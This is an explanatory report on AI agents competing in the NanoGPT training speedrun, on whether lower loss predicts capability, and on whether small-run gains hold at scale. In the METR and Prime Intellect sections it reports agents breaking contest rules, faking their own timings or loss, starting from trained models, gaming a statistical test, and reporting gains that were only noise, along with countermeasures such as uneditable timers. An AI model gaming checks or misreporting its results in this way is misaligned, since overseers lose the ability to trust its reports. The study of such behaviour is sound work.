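
The agents needed frequent supervision. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but also when an agent broke the contest's rules or spent too long on one method. Despite instructions never to stop, Claude Code kept declaring its work finished and waiting for a reply, and lost about 22 hours this way in its first session alone. Codex rarely paused, but it sometimes spent hours on the same few settings. Both agents tended to add components and rarely checked whether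 the old ones still helped. When Claude did a thorough round of removing components and retuning the rest, it gained about 20 steps, a third of its final margin over the human record.

Both agents could read the public repository, including open submissions not yet accepted as records. Trendshift's *PrimeIntellect-ai/experiments-autonomous-speedrunning*, a page that collects posts about the project, quotes X user vvvincent_c, who called the results overblown and misleading because nearly all the improvements came from copying human records and open submissions. He noted that the instructions for Codex's last session required it to fetch four particular human submissions as its starting point.

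Prime Intellect's own account largely supports his view. The company says the agents "need upstream human records to keep improving", and it traces one of Claude's main components, Contra-Muon, to an open submission that Claude found only because a restart made it check the repository again. During a phase when every idea had to pass a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline. The agents' contribution was to combine, tune and prune other people's methods, which was enough to beat the best human combination by 2%.

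In June the company Recursive claimed that its system had set new records in small-model training speed, training on a fixed budget and GPU code. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the same loop of proposing, running and validating, with many lines of research going at once.

### What the gains cost

An agent that beats a record after 10,000 runs may still not be worth the cost. In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure that accounts for cost, called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human below that budget and less above it.

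The method requires an estimate of what human progress costs. METR interviewed two prolific speedrunners about six of their records, which together took about 142 hours and reduced training time by 9.8%. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from the code and the discussion around it, then scaled those estimates up because they were lower than the contributors' own. METR estimated that each 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of work, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

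METR then ran six models on the main track, starting from record 78, which takes 85.56 seconds. Each run had 32 H100 GPUs and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Afterwards METR took every solution reported as an improvement and reran it at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had reported steady gains, but these came from chance variation in timing, and their final recipes were no faster than the baseline when retested. Opus 4.8 had a real gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which give expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300.

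These horizons depend heavily on the assumed human rate. If a person can gain 1% for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if the same gain takes $10,000, it rises to $14,400. METR thinks it probably underestimated the human effort, because its count leaves out the research papers that contributors drew on. This would make the agents look worse than they are. The agents' costs also include GPU time, while the humans' costs include only labour. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. Each of the two speedrunners had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records, and one of them told METR that "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

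The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the two best agents' changes and judged about 70% of the ideas good enough to merge. Those ideas accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's overhaul of the code that feeds text to the GPUs, which the model had found by timing each training step. He also approved of Opus 4.8's main improvement, which saved about 60 steps by giving more of the schedule to the final stage of training. He rejected changes that were fitted too closely to the target loss, such as freezing part of the network once the loss was within 0.001 of it. He described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs", useful in the speedrun but of little help for other models.

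Those rejections show that the target is somewhat imprecise. Loss and training time are measured exactly, but the speedrun community also wants changes that would be useful elsewhere, and a person has to judge whether they would be.

In early versions of METR's task, agents tried to report their own times, start from a model they had already trained, or make up the loss. To prevent this, METR moved the timer and the loss calculation into files that the agent cannot edit, and added a check that the model is untrained when the clock starts.

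Agents also made modest progress on *NanoGPT-Bench*, a benchmark from Intology, whose own agent is one of the four in the record book. Codex, Claude Code and Karpathy's autoresearch recovered 9.3% of the progress people had made. According to Prime Intellect, the agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100s with no internet, while the human progress took five months. The agents used most of their compute to tune hyperparameters. Claude Code and autoresearch discussed algorithmic changes more often than Codex did, but they still tended to avoid implementing them.

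### Eighteen models without the internet

Prime Intellect returned to the optimizer track in August 2026 and cut off the agents' internet access, partly because it suspected that reading other people's submissions had narrowed their search. It ran 18 models in 153 runs. Each run used eight H200 GPUs, and some lasted more than a week. The agents were given a tuned baseline that needs 3,290 steps and were told only that a better method exists. The latest human claim, still awaiting acceptance, was 2,600 steps. The company scored each model by the share of this 690-step gap it closed.

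In earlier runs, agents had gamed the statistical test and stopped training too soon. The eight-run rule was a response to this, and it uses fixed seeds and a checking program that agents cannot edit. Another language model audited every run hourly, but the company stopped the audits after hundreds of reports showed no cheating.

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the best result for each model. A selection:

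| Model (developer) | Steps after 24 hours | Best result, in steps | Share of gap closed | Length of run, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
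| Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 3,120 | 3,105 | 26.8% | 2.0 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 3,160 | 3,120 | 24.6% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

Prime Intellect extended only the promising runs, so the best results in the table partly reflect which models got more time. Fable 5 made half of its progress after the first day. But Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when the company compared models at equal time, number of experiments or amount of output. Small differences mean little. Fable 5 and Opus 5 were 35 steps apart after 24 hours, while two runs of the same model typically differed by 54. Results also varied with the software around the model. Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps in Prime Intellect's harness and 2,974 in another.

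The starting point explains part of the difference between closing 82% of the gap and a 1.5% speed-up. Opus 4.8, which appears in both studies, cut 8% of the steps from Prime Intellect's baseline, but only 1.5% of the time from a main-track record that already contained two years of refinements. Agents do well when the literature contains good ideas that nobody has yet applied to the recipe, and progress slows once people have used up those ideas.

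GPT-5.5's results suggest how much the human submissions had helped in May. It got down to 2,950 steps that month with access to them, but only to 3,234 in August without them. The comparison is rough because the May run lasted two weeks and used far more computing, whereas Prime Intellect gave up on the August run after about a day.

Models without internet access can still use what they learned in training. METR discarded an earlier set of runs that started from a 2024 record because the models recognised the improvements that followed. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one. METR found no such knowledge of anything after record 78. Prime Intellect acknowledges that its models have different knowledge cutoffs, so a newer model may have been trained on more of the relevant papers.

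Developers could also train their models directly on the speedrun. Elie Bakouch, who led the August study, recommends this in a talk, *the era of (auto) research* (Bakouch, 2026), because beating the record supplies an automatic reward. METR notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it trains its models this way. If either does, its models' speedrun results would overstate how well they optimize anything else.

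### What separated strong agents from weak ones

Almost every model in the August study came up with the same winning ideas, such as limiting the size of weight updates, keeping the learning rate high for longer, and averaging the weights near the end of training. The agents differed in how they tested these ideas.

Weak agents gave up on a whole family of methods after one bad run and discarded gains too small to set a record on their own. They also blamed ideas for failures caused by their own bugs. Grok 4.5 abandoned a useful way of normalizing updates twice, both times because it had made a scaling error in the code. The agents in the May study also dropped promising methods too early, because they often tried a new optimizer without first retuning the learning rate.

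Strong agents repeated borderline tests on three seeds and ran all eight only when their own estimate of the noise justified it. They also went back to failed ideas, because an idea that does nothing under one recipe may help under a later one. Opus 5 set a record by retuning a setting it had already tried under an older recipe, and late in its run Fable 5 gained 31 steps from a single retest. When changing one setting at a time stopped working, Fable 5 began to test pairs of changes that a loop keeping only individual improvements would never find, because each change made things worse alone but the two helped together.

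The strong agents also removed components that no longer helped. They found these by switching off the other components one by one after each accepted change, a procedure called ablation. Kimi K3 added a new kind of normalization and then deleted two mechanisms that had produced its previous record, because the normalization had made them useless.

Some agents built small simulations to avoid using a training run. Kimi K3 suspected that Muon's polynomial was too crude, since it left the singular values anywhere between 0.68 and 1.13. It searched for better coefficients in simulation and found some that brought every value to within 0.1% of 1 when the arithmetic was precise enough. It then trained a model with them, and the loss was 0.002 nats higher than before. That difference is within the noise of single runs, but the improvement K3 had expected did not appear. The simulation gave K3 a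 target it could measure exactly with little compute, but one training run was enough to show that it was the wrong target.

### Why no new method appeared

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. This surprised Prime Intellect, because the agents seemed to understand the mathematics well. The company could not tell whether the cause was the speedrun or a real limit of the models. Too much exposure to human submissions is an unlikely explanation, because agents without internet access were only slightly more creative, in the company's judgement, and still produced methods related to published techniques.

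The contest's incentives may explain part of it. An agent gets credit for reducing the number of steps, and tuning is the safest way to do that. METR's language-model estimates suggest that an invented change takes people about eight times as much effort per 1% of speed-up as an imported one. Those estimates agree poorly with what contributors remember, but it is believable that inventing takes more effort. A loop that discards any change that scores worse will also tend to drop a new optimizer before anyone has tuned it.

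Human contestants also invent new methods, though they face the same incentives. By METR's count, a third of the main-track records since January 2025 contain an idea that originated in the speedrun, including a form of attention unlike any earlier one. One person METR interviewed seldom reads papers and deliberately looks for strange ideas by inspecting the weights of trained models. The contest's incentives are therefore a weaker explanation for how little the agents invent, although the human records came from dozens of people over more than a year.

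The comparison is also less exact than the step counts because METR and Prime Intellect define novelty differently. METR counts an idea as invented if its core originated in the speedrun, while Prime Intellect was looking for a fundamentally new method, a stricter standard. Some of the agents' changes might count as inventions under METR's definition, and many of the human inventions might not meet Prime Intellect's. Researchers can use the loss to establish that a recipe is faster, but they still have to judge whether the idea behind it is new.

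## Does a lower loss mean a more capable model?

An agent that lowers a small model's loss has done something useful only if lower-loss models are also better at the tasks people care about. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that they are. He proposes that all developers use log-perplexity, another name for the loss, as a shared measure of progress, and he gives figures for OpenAI's own models. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, and a more recent model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics.

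In the same figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, though they came out almost three years apart. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training. Pachocki concedes part of this, since writing out its reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer after GPT-4, and if it did not correct for the longer tokens, pretraining improved more than the figures show.

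Size, data and training methods all changed from one of these models to the next, so the figures can't separate their effects. A research agent only has to choose between two recipes that use the same amount of computing. The best evidence on whether loss is a good guide to that choice comes from experiments that vary one thing at a time across many small models.

### From compute to loss to task score

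Researchers usually predict a model's score on a task in two steps. They first fit a scaling law, a formula that gives the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

A, B, α and β are constants that make the formula match a set of smaller models. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model because text is never fully predictable. The second step is a curve from loss to task score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, discuss a common form of it:

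score = a × exp(c × loss) + b

When this form fits, plotting the score against exp(c × loss) gives a straight line, which researchers can extend to predict the scores of models they have not trained yet.

Accuracy often makes the second step unreliable, because it ignores most of what a model learns. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 1% and a wrong answer 20%. With more training, the right answer reaches 10%. The loss on it has fallen from 4.6 to 2.3 nats, but the wrong answer is still more likely, so the model still scores zero. Long answers make the problem worse. A model that gets each token right with a probability of 0.7 will get 20 in a row right less than once in a thousand attempts. At 0.9 it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 0.97, 54%. The loss per token falls steadily, from 0.36 to 0.11 to 0.03, while accuracy stays near zero and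 then rises sharply.

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, avoid this by predicting a different quantity, the model's loss on the correct answer when the question is the text before it. They found that this task loss follows from the pretraining loss by a shifted power law:

task loss ≈ K × (pretraining loss − E₀)^κ + E₁

E₀ is the irreducible loss on the pretraining text. E₁ is the lowest task loss a model could reach by training on that text, even with unlimited size and data. K and κ are fitted constants. The team trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters on six collections of text. Curves fitted to these models gave good predictions for larger ones trained with 20 times the compute.

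The exponent κ determines how much a further drop in pretraining loss lowers the task loss. If K is 1 and κ is 0.5, cutting the excess (the pretraining loss minus E₀) from 1.0 to 0.8 lowers the task loss by 0.11, and cutting it from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers the task loss by 0.19. If κ is 2, the same two cuts lower it by 0.36 and 0.12. On multiple-choice tasks, Brandfonbrener and colleagues often found a κ below 1, so equal drops in pretraining loss lowered the task loss more as models got better. They suspect that such questions resemble rare parts of the training text, which models learn late. Models trained on text with little code showed the opposite pattern when tested on code, and past a certain point, getting better at predicting English hardly helped them predict programs.

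An agent that improves the architecture or the optimizer moves the model along the curve towards E₁ but never below it. Lowering E₁ requires changing the training text.

### How regular the curves are

Lourie, Hu and Cho checked how often task scores follow such a neat curve. They sorted 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues by the shape of the relationship between loss and score. On 18 tasks, or 39%, the score improved smoothly and closely fitted a straight line after a transformation like the one above. On the other 28, as the loss fell, the score got worse, changed direction, showed no trend, was too noisy to fit well, or jumped suddenly in a way that is hard to extrapolate.

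A lower loss helps on more than the 39% of tasks where researchers can predict the score. Scores on a task with a sudden jump do improve as the loss falls, and scores on a noisy task may too. An agent doesn't need to predict the score, only to know which of two models is better. The 39% figure also doesn't refute Gadre and colleagues, who, according to Brandfonbrener and colleagues, claimed predictability only for an average over carefully chosen tasks. The main problem is the tasks on which scores fall or change direction as the loss falls, because an agent could keep a change that lowers the loss and get a worse model.

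Small differences in experimental setup also changed the curves. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that appear both in Gadre's study and in DataDecide, a 2025 project on choosing pretraining data with small experiments. They used 200 DataDecide checkpoints, covering five model sizes, five corpora and eight points in training. They give three of the ten tasks as examples of a changed trend. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores followed a clean curve in DataDecide but changed direction in Gadre's study, which offered fewer answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend across the wider range of losses in Gadre's study but none in DataDecide, where the models' losses were too close together to reveal one. When loss and score appear unrelated, the cause may therefore be the choice of models rather than the task.

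### The same data, the same curve

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found much more regularity by studying what changes the relationship between a model's loss on general text and its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The team plotted the first loss against the second for over 6,000 checkpoints. Checkpoints from one training recipe fell along a single curve. The team then changed one part of the recipe, trained again, and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the same curve.

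Changing the pretraining data moved the curve a lot. Changing the tokenizer or architecture moved it only slightly, and changing the model size, context length or optimizer settings had almost no effect. The architectures included Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which processes text quite differently. The table below compares models of about 420 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens. The general-text column is an average over five corpora, and the benchmark column is an average loss on correct answers.

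| Pretraining data | Architecture | Loss on general text | Loss on benchmark answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |

One Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu (web pages selected for educational value) and another trained on C4 (general web pages) have almost the same loss on general text, 3.63 and 3.61, but their losses on benchmark answers differ by 0.87. The models trained on The Pile have the lowest loss on general text but do much worse on the benchmarks than either FineWeb-Edu model. Choosing a corpus by average validation loss would therefore have meant choosing the wrong one for these tasks.

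Within each corpus, the two architectures are close but not identical. On FineWeb-Edu, Llama has the lower loss on general text but is 0.16 worse on benchmark answers, and a smaller pair of models shows a similar gap. This hardly matters when comparing models that differ widely in loss. For a loop that accumulates gains of a few thousandths of a nat, however, the correspondence is too coarse to show that any one gain carries over to benchmark questions.

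The evidence on optimizers is also weaker than the conclusion suggests. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared two learning-rate schedules, two learning rates and two amounts of weight decay. They tried two closely related optimizers, Adam and AdamW, but dropped Adam because its models generally failed to converge. Their experiments therefore don't show whether a model trained with Muon, the optimizer used in many speedrun records, falls on the same curve. They also mention possible exceptions, including a method that starts with a shallow network and adds layers during training, which changes the relationship between perplexity and accuracy.

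In their later work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues call the link between loss and ability the "perplexity-capability correspondence". They rely on it for research that improves the model while the data stays the same, and say that research on the data probably needs other techniques. The correspondence is compatible with the irregular curves that Lourie, Hu and Cho found, because two models with the same loss can have the same ability on a task even if that ability rises and then falls as the loss decreases. Such a task does contradict the further assumption that the model with the lower loss is the better one.

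Choosing batch size by loss does seem to work. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) compares batch sizes for models of 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters, using both validation loss and eight benchmarks. Where the benchmark results showed a clear optimum, it was close to 64 at every model size, matching the optimum for loss. The benchmark results were much noisier, so finding the optimum by loss took less measurement.

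Karpathy's autoresearch and the speedrun's optimizer track don't let the agent change the training text. If an agent changes the architecture or training settings and the loss drops a lot, we can therefore have some confidence that the base model is better.

### Changing the data changes the measurement

A validation set is a sample of some kind of text, and a model can get better at predicting it just by training on more text of that kind. OpenAI, for example, measures loss on its own internal code. Pachocki notes that GPT-2's and GPT-3's ability to predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities, given what they trained on. Microsoft has since reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on the same test, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The losses are comparable because the companies use the same tokenizer, but they don't show that the models are equally capable,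 since the training data may differ.

Changing the validation text can reverse a comparison between models. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large corpus, on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models scored better at a given loss on C4, but the C4 models scored better at a given loss on code in 100 programming languages. A likely reason is that RedPajama contains much more code, so a C4 model has to be stronger overall to reach the same loss on code. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, the two corpora looked equal with one validation set and clearly different with the other.

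The difficulty remains when loss is measured separately on each source of training text. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) distinguishes three properties that researchers often treat as one. The loss on a source may fall simply because training is progressing, or because the model is getting more practice on that source, and neither means that including the source helps on the task the developer cares about. To test whether a source helps, the experiments kept 70% of the corpus as ordinary Python code and varied the rest. In runs where the proportions could change freely, a source called Add reduced the share of OpenCodeInstruct, a collection of coding examples, to below 5%. The resulting models' pass@20 on programming problems was 2.4 to 11.0 percentage points lower than in comparable models trained with fixed proportions.

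Developers who choose data still want to avoid a full training run for every candidate. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, used a version of the two-step method to compare three mixtures, one heavy in web pages, one in mathematics and one in fine-tuning examples. The team predicted benchmark scores from each mixture's extrapolated losses on ten validation sets and from the model's loss on answers it had generated itself, on the theory that this second loss is lower when the model can answer correctly. The mixture heavy in fine-tuning examples had the lowest predicted score on every benchmark except two mathematics tests. When the team trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, the same mixture had the best average over 13 benchmarks at every checkpoint, and the web-heavy mixture had the worst.

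The predictions are based on extrapolated losses, so each ranking could be right at its own scale, but a developer still has to decide which to trust. When the loop changes only the optimizer, one number is usually enough to decide.

### After fine-tuning

These comparisons mostly concern base models, but users get post-trained models. Two base models with the same loss may respond differently to post-training. Liu and colleagues had already reported by 2022 that models with equal pretraining loss could differ in downstream performance.

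In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) tested how well perplexity predicts a model's performance after fine-tuning. They made 50 versions of a one-billion-parameter model by continuing its pretraining on 100 billion tokens in different ways. They then fine-tuned each version on three kinds of task: common-sense reasoning, answering questions from retrieved documents, and answering from memory. Among the 1,225 possible pairs of versions, the one with lower perplexity performed better after fine-tuning in only 33% to 38% of pairs, depending on the task, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

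A result so far below 50% means that the version with lower perplexity usually did worse after fine-tuning. This is probably because the versions differed in training objective as well as data. Some were trained to predict the next token, which is what perplexity measures. Others were trained to fill in hidden stretches of text, or on a mixture of tasks, which can help a model in fine-tuning while leaving it worse at next-token prediction. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against letting an agent change the training objective and then judging the result by next-token loss, but much weaker evidence about a loop that keeps both the objective and the data fixed.

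Longer pretraining can also lower the loss while making a model harder to adapt, as shown in 2025 work by Springer and colleagues that *TailSFT* (2026) cites. *dont just train for performance*, an essay on adaptability, stresses that larger models are generally easier to adapt, but that training on more text without adding parameters doesn't bring this benefit. This matters for an agent with a fixed time budget because it can often lower the loss by training a smaller model on more text in the same time.

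The harm is not always large. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) describes using one set of conversations to fine-tune checkpoints from different points in a pretraining run. With longer pretraining, the fine-tuned model's loss kept falling on similar conversations but levelled off or rose slightly on a different set. In direct comparisons of chat answers, models fine-tuned from the later checkpoints did about as well as the model fine-tuned from the final one.

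Some base models seem to adapt poorly only because they were fine-tuned with the wrong settings. *Experiment 950*, a project log, describes an 8-billion-parameter model that had a decent loss and did well on MMLU but was very bad at following instructions after fine-tuning. The same fine-tuning recipe had worked well on two other base models, so the team worried that theirs was fundamentally broken. A much higher learning rate during fine-tuning fixed many of the problems, and the team also found bugs in how it formatted conversations. An agent that compares base models with a single fine-tuning recipe could reject a good one for the same reason.

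### Targets between loss and task score

Because general validation loss may not reflect the task and accuracy is noisy, researchers look for an intermediate measure, usually the probability that the model gives to correct answers, often expressed in bits per byte. Heineman and colleagues found that this measure has a higher signal-to-noise ratio than accuracy on most benchmarks. In one of Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments, a Mamba model never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, while its loss on the correct answers kept following the expected curve. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) studies mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Even with one billion active parameters, accuracy was near chance on every task except HellaSwag, but the loss on the tasks roughly followed the validation loss.

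This kind of target is most useful when the base models were trained on different data, because every model is scored on the same answers. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) applies it to coding agents. Its target is the number of bits per byte a base model needs to predict the decisive actions in recorded attempts to fix software bugs. The researchers gave three base models the same 16.8-billion-token fine-tuning and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of real bugs.

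| Base model | Bits per byte on decisive actions | Bugs fixed after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.149 | 28.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.100 | 53.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 0.092 | 61.2% |

The three models fall in the right order, but that would happen by luck one time in six. Comparisons with the developers' own post-trained models showed the same general trend, which makes luck less likely. However, the three models differ far more from one another than two versions of a recipe in a research loop would.

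Answer probability may also rise without a matching gain in knowledge. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results, enlarging a Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu from 365 to 417 million parameters lowered its loss on general text by only 0.09, but lowered its loss on MMLU answers from 3.52 to 2.24. The larger model had probably become familiar with the form of the answers, since such a small enlargement can't have taught it that much about academic subjects. An agent that optimizes answer probability could get the same effect by adding training text in the benchmark's format. Comparing the correct answer's probability with those of the wrong options would remove part of this effect, because familiarity with the format raises all of them.

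Zeng and colleagues tested several alternatives to ordinary perplexity, including perplexity on hidden stretches of text and the base model's score on document questions when the prompt included five worked examples. They also trained a classifier to combine five such measures. The table gives the share of pairs in which each method picked the version that did better after fine-tuning.

| Method | Common sense | Questions with documents | Questions from memory |
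|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on hidden text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Score with worked examples | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Trained classifier | 75% | 73% | 75% |

Even the classifier is wrong about a quarter of the time, and it is most reliable when the two versions differ widely. A hill-climbing loop mostly compares similar versions, so these methods would work better there as a filter that removes weak candidates than as the final test.

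A more direct option is to fine-tune every candidate briefly and score the result. *No Second Run* (2026) calls this Tiny-SFT and uses it to follow a model through pretraining. At times the base model's average benchmark score seemed to have stalled while its score after the short fine-tuning was still rising, and the two methods ranked checkpoints differently. Another of the paper's measures, learning aptitude, varies the amount of fine-tuning data n and fits a line:

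score = b + k × log₁₀(n / n₀)

where b is the score with the smallest amount, n₀, and k is the gain from each tenfold increase. A checkpoint with a lower b but a higher k could overtake another once a developer fine-tunes it on enough data. Measuring this takes several fine-tuning runs for each checkpoint, whereas validation loss takes none.

Models that score alike after a short fine-tuning run can still diverge later. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly pretrained model and trained each on a different final 500 million tokens, at most 1% of the amount the model had already been trained on. After identical fine-tuning, the six scored within about one point of each other on instruction following, refusals and general capability. They then went through an identical next stage of post-training and ended with very different results,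 whether that stage was preference training or reinforcement learning.

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* likewise reports that high scores after fine-tuning do not reliably predict results after reinforcement learning, and that starting from the higher-scoring model sometimes gives a much worse outcome. *TailSFT* names two better predictors from that line of work: the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts, and its loss on held-out examples.

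## Do improvements found in small training runs hold at large scale?

Agents measure loss on small models, but developers mostly want to lower the loss of large ones. The speedrun's model has 124 million parameters and trains in minutes, whereas Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has about a trillion. The small model's loss is a proxy even for a developer who cares only about loss. Agents use it because large runs need so much compute. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, compute grows with the square of the model's size, so a model a thousand times larger needs a million times as much.

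A change that saves 10% of the compute on a small model may save 10% at every size. The saving may also grow or shrink as models get larger, or the change may end up increasing the compute needed.

### How a ranking reverses

Suppose the lowest loss that a recipe can reach with compute C is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−a)

where E is the irreducible loss, A sets how far above E the recipe starts, and a sets how fast extra compute closes the distance. Let C be 1 for a single small run. In this invented example, recipe P has A = 1.58 and a = 0.090, recipe Q has A = 1.62 and a = 0.095, and both have E = 1.70.

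| Compute (small run = 1) | Loss with P | Loss with Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.280 | 3.320 |
| 100 | 2.744 | 2.746 |
| 10,000 | 2.390 | 2.375 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.156 | 2.136 |

The curves cross where A_P × C^(−0.090) = A_Q × C^(−0.095), which gives

C = (1.62 / 1.58)^(1 / 0.005) ≈ 150

In the small run, Q needs 30% more compute than P to reach the same loss, but at a million times the compute, P needs 63% more than Q. An agent that tests only small runs will discard Q. Running more seeds won't prevent this, because the loss gap of 0.040 nats is about 30 times the speedrun's seed noise.

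Somewhat larger runs would help. At 16 times the compute, P's lead falls to 0.014 nats, whereas it would be 0.031 if the two recipes had the same exponent. The agent could detect that difference and suspect that Q will catch up, but it would struggle to predict when, because the crossing point is very sensitive to the exponents. If Q's exponent were 0.092 instead of 0.095, the curves would cross at about 270,000 times the small run's compute instead of 150 times.

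### Gains that grow with scale

Switching from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers is an improvement whose benefit grows with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the compute that LSTMs and transformers trained at several sizes needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extrapolating to the compute of large 2023 models gives a factor of 352, for a transformer trained with the rule developers first used to choose model size.

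The rule for sizing models is another example. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers with more compute should increase the number of parameters much faster than the amount of training text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate, a rule now called Chinchilla scaling. Later researchers traced the 2020 result partly to the small size of Kaplan's models. By then, several developers had trained large models on too little text. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction improved compute efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale, but by much less for small models.

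Together, these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains in their reconstruction, measured on a logarithmic scale. The exact factors are uncertain because their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters. When they made the difference between the two architectures' exponents 25% larger or smaller, the two changes still accounted for most of the gains.

Smaller refinements, by contrast, gave about the same gain at every size tested. Gundlach and colleagues measured this by taking a modern transformer and undoing four later improvements, including the activation function and the placement of normalization layers. This is encouraging for agents, because most of what they find is of this kind. However, all the tested changes together, including the switch from LSTMs, improved efficiency by a factor of only 7.9, much less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separately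 measured gains. An agent that measures 20 changes one by one and multiplies the results will therefore overestimate the total gain.

Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some methods hurt small models but help large ones. An automated research loop that keeps only changes that lower a small model's loss would discard such a method after testing it once.

### Speed-ups that shrink

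The advantages of new optimizers seem to shrink as models get larger. The standard optimizer is AdamW, which scales the update for each weight separately. By 2025, many papers had claimed that a new optimizer trained models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of text (about 20 tokens per parameter).

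They tuned every optimizer with the same care, varying one setting at a time over a grid of values, adopting the best value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and continuing until no change helped. This tuning mattered because many earlier papers had used a poorly tuned GPT-3 recipe as their AdamW baseline. Changing only the recipe's learning rate made AdamW twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, so a new optimizer could have looked twice as fast just by having a better learning rate. Giving all the optimizers identical settings would also be unfair, because the best settings differ between optimizers. Lion, one of the eleven tested, works best with a weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1.

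After this tuning, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The speedup from the best ones, including Muon and a related method called SOAP, fell from about 1.4 times at 130 million parameters to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, the models trained with Muon and AdamW averaged 66.98 and 67.15 points respectively on ten benchmarks, so Muon's remaining advantage in loss did not appear in the benchmark average.

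The ranking of optimizers also depended on the length of training. Muon was the fastest up to four times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at eight times. Loss curves also crossed within a run as the learning rate decayed, so comparing optimizers before the end of training could favor the wrong one. Even if every run finishes its schedule, loops with short runs, like Karpathy's with its five-minute limit, could still pick an optimizer that falls behind in longer training.

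Wen and colleagues then fitted scaling laws to their results and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Their formulas put Muon's loss 0.016 nats below AdamW's at 1.2 billion parameters and 0.002 nats above it at 7 billion. The prediction is weak because the 0.002 gap is smaller than the typical error of the fits, which is 0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon. The formulas also give Muon an irreducible loss 0.07 nats higher than AdamW's. Both optimizers trained on the same text, so most of that difference probably comes from the fitting.

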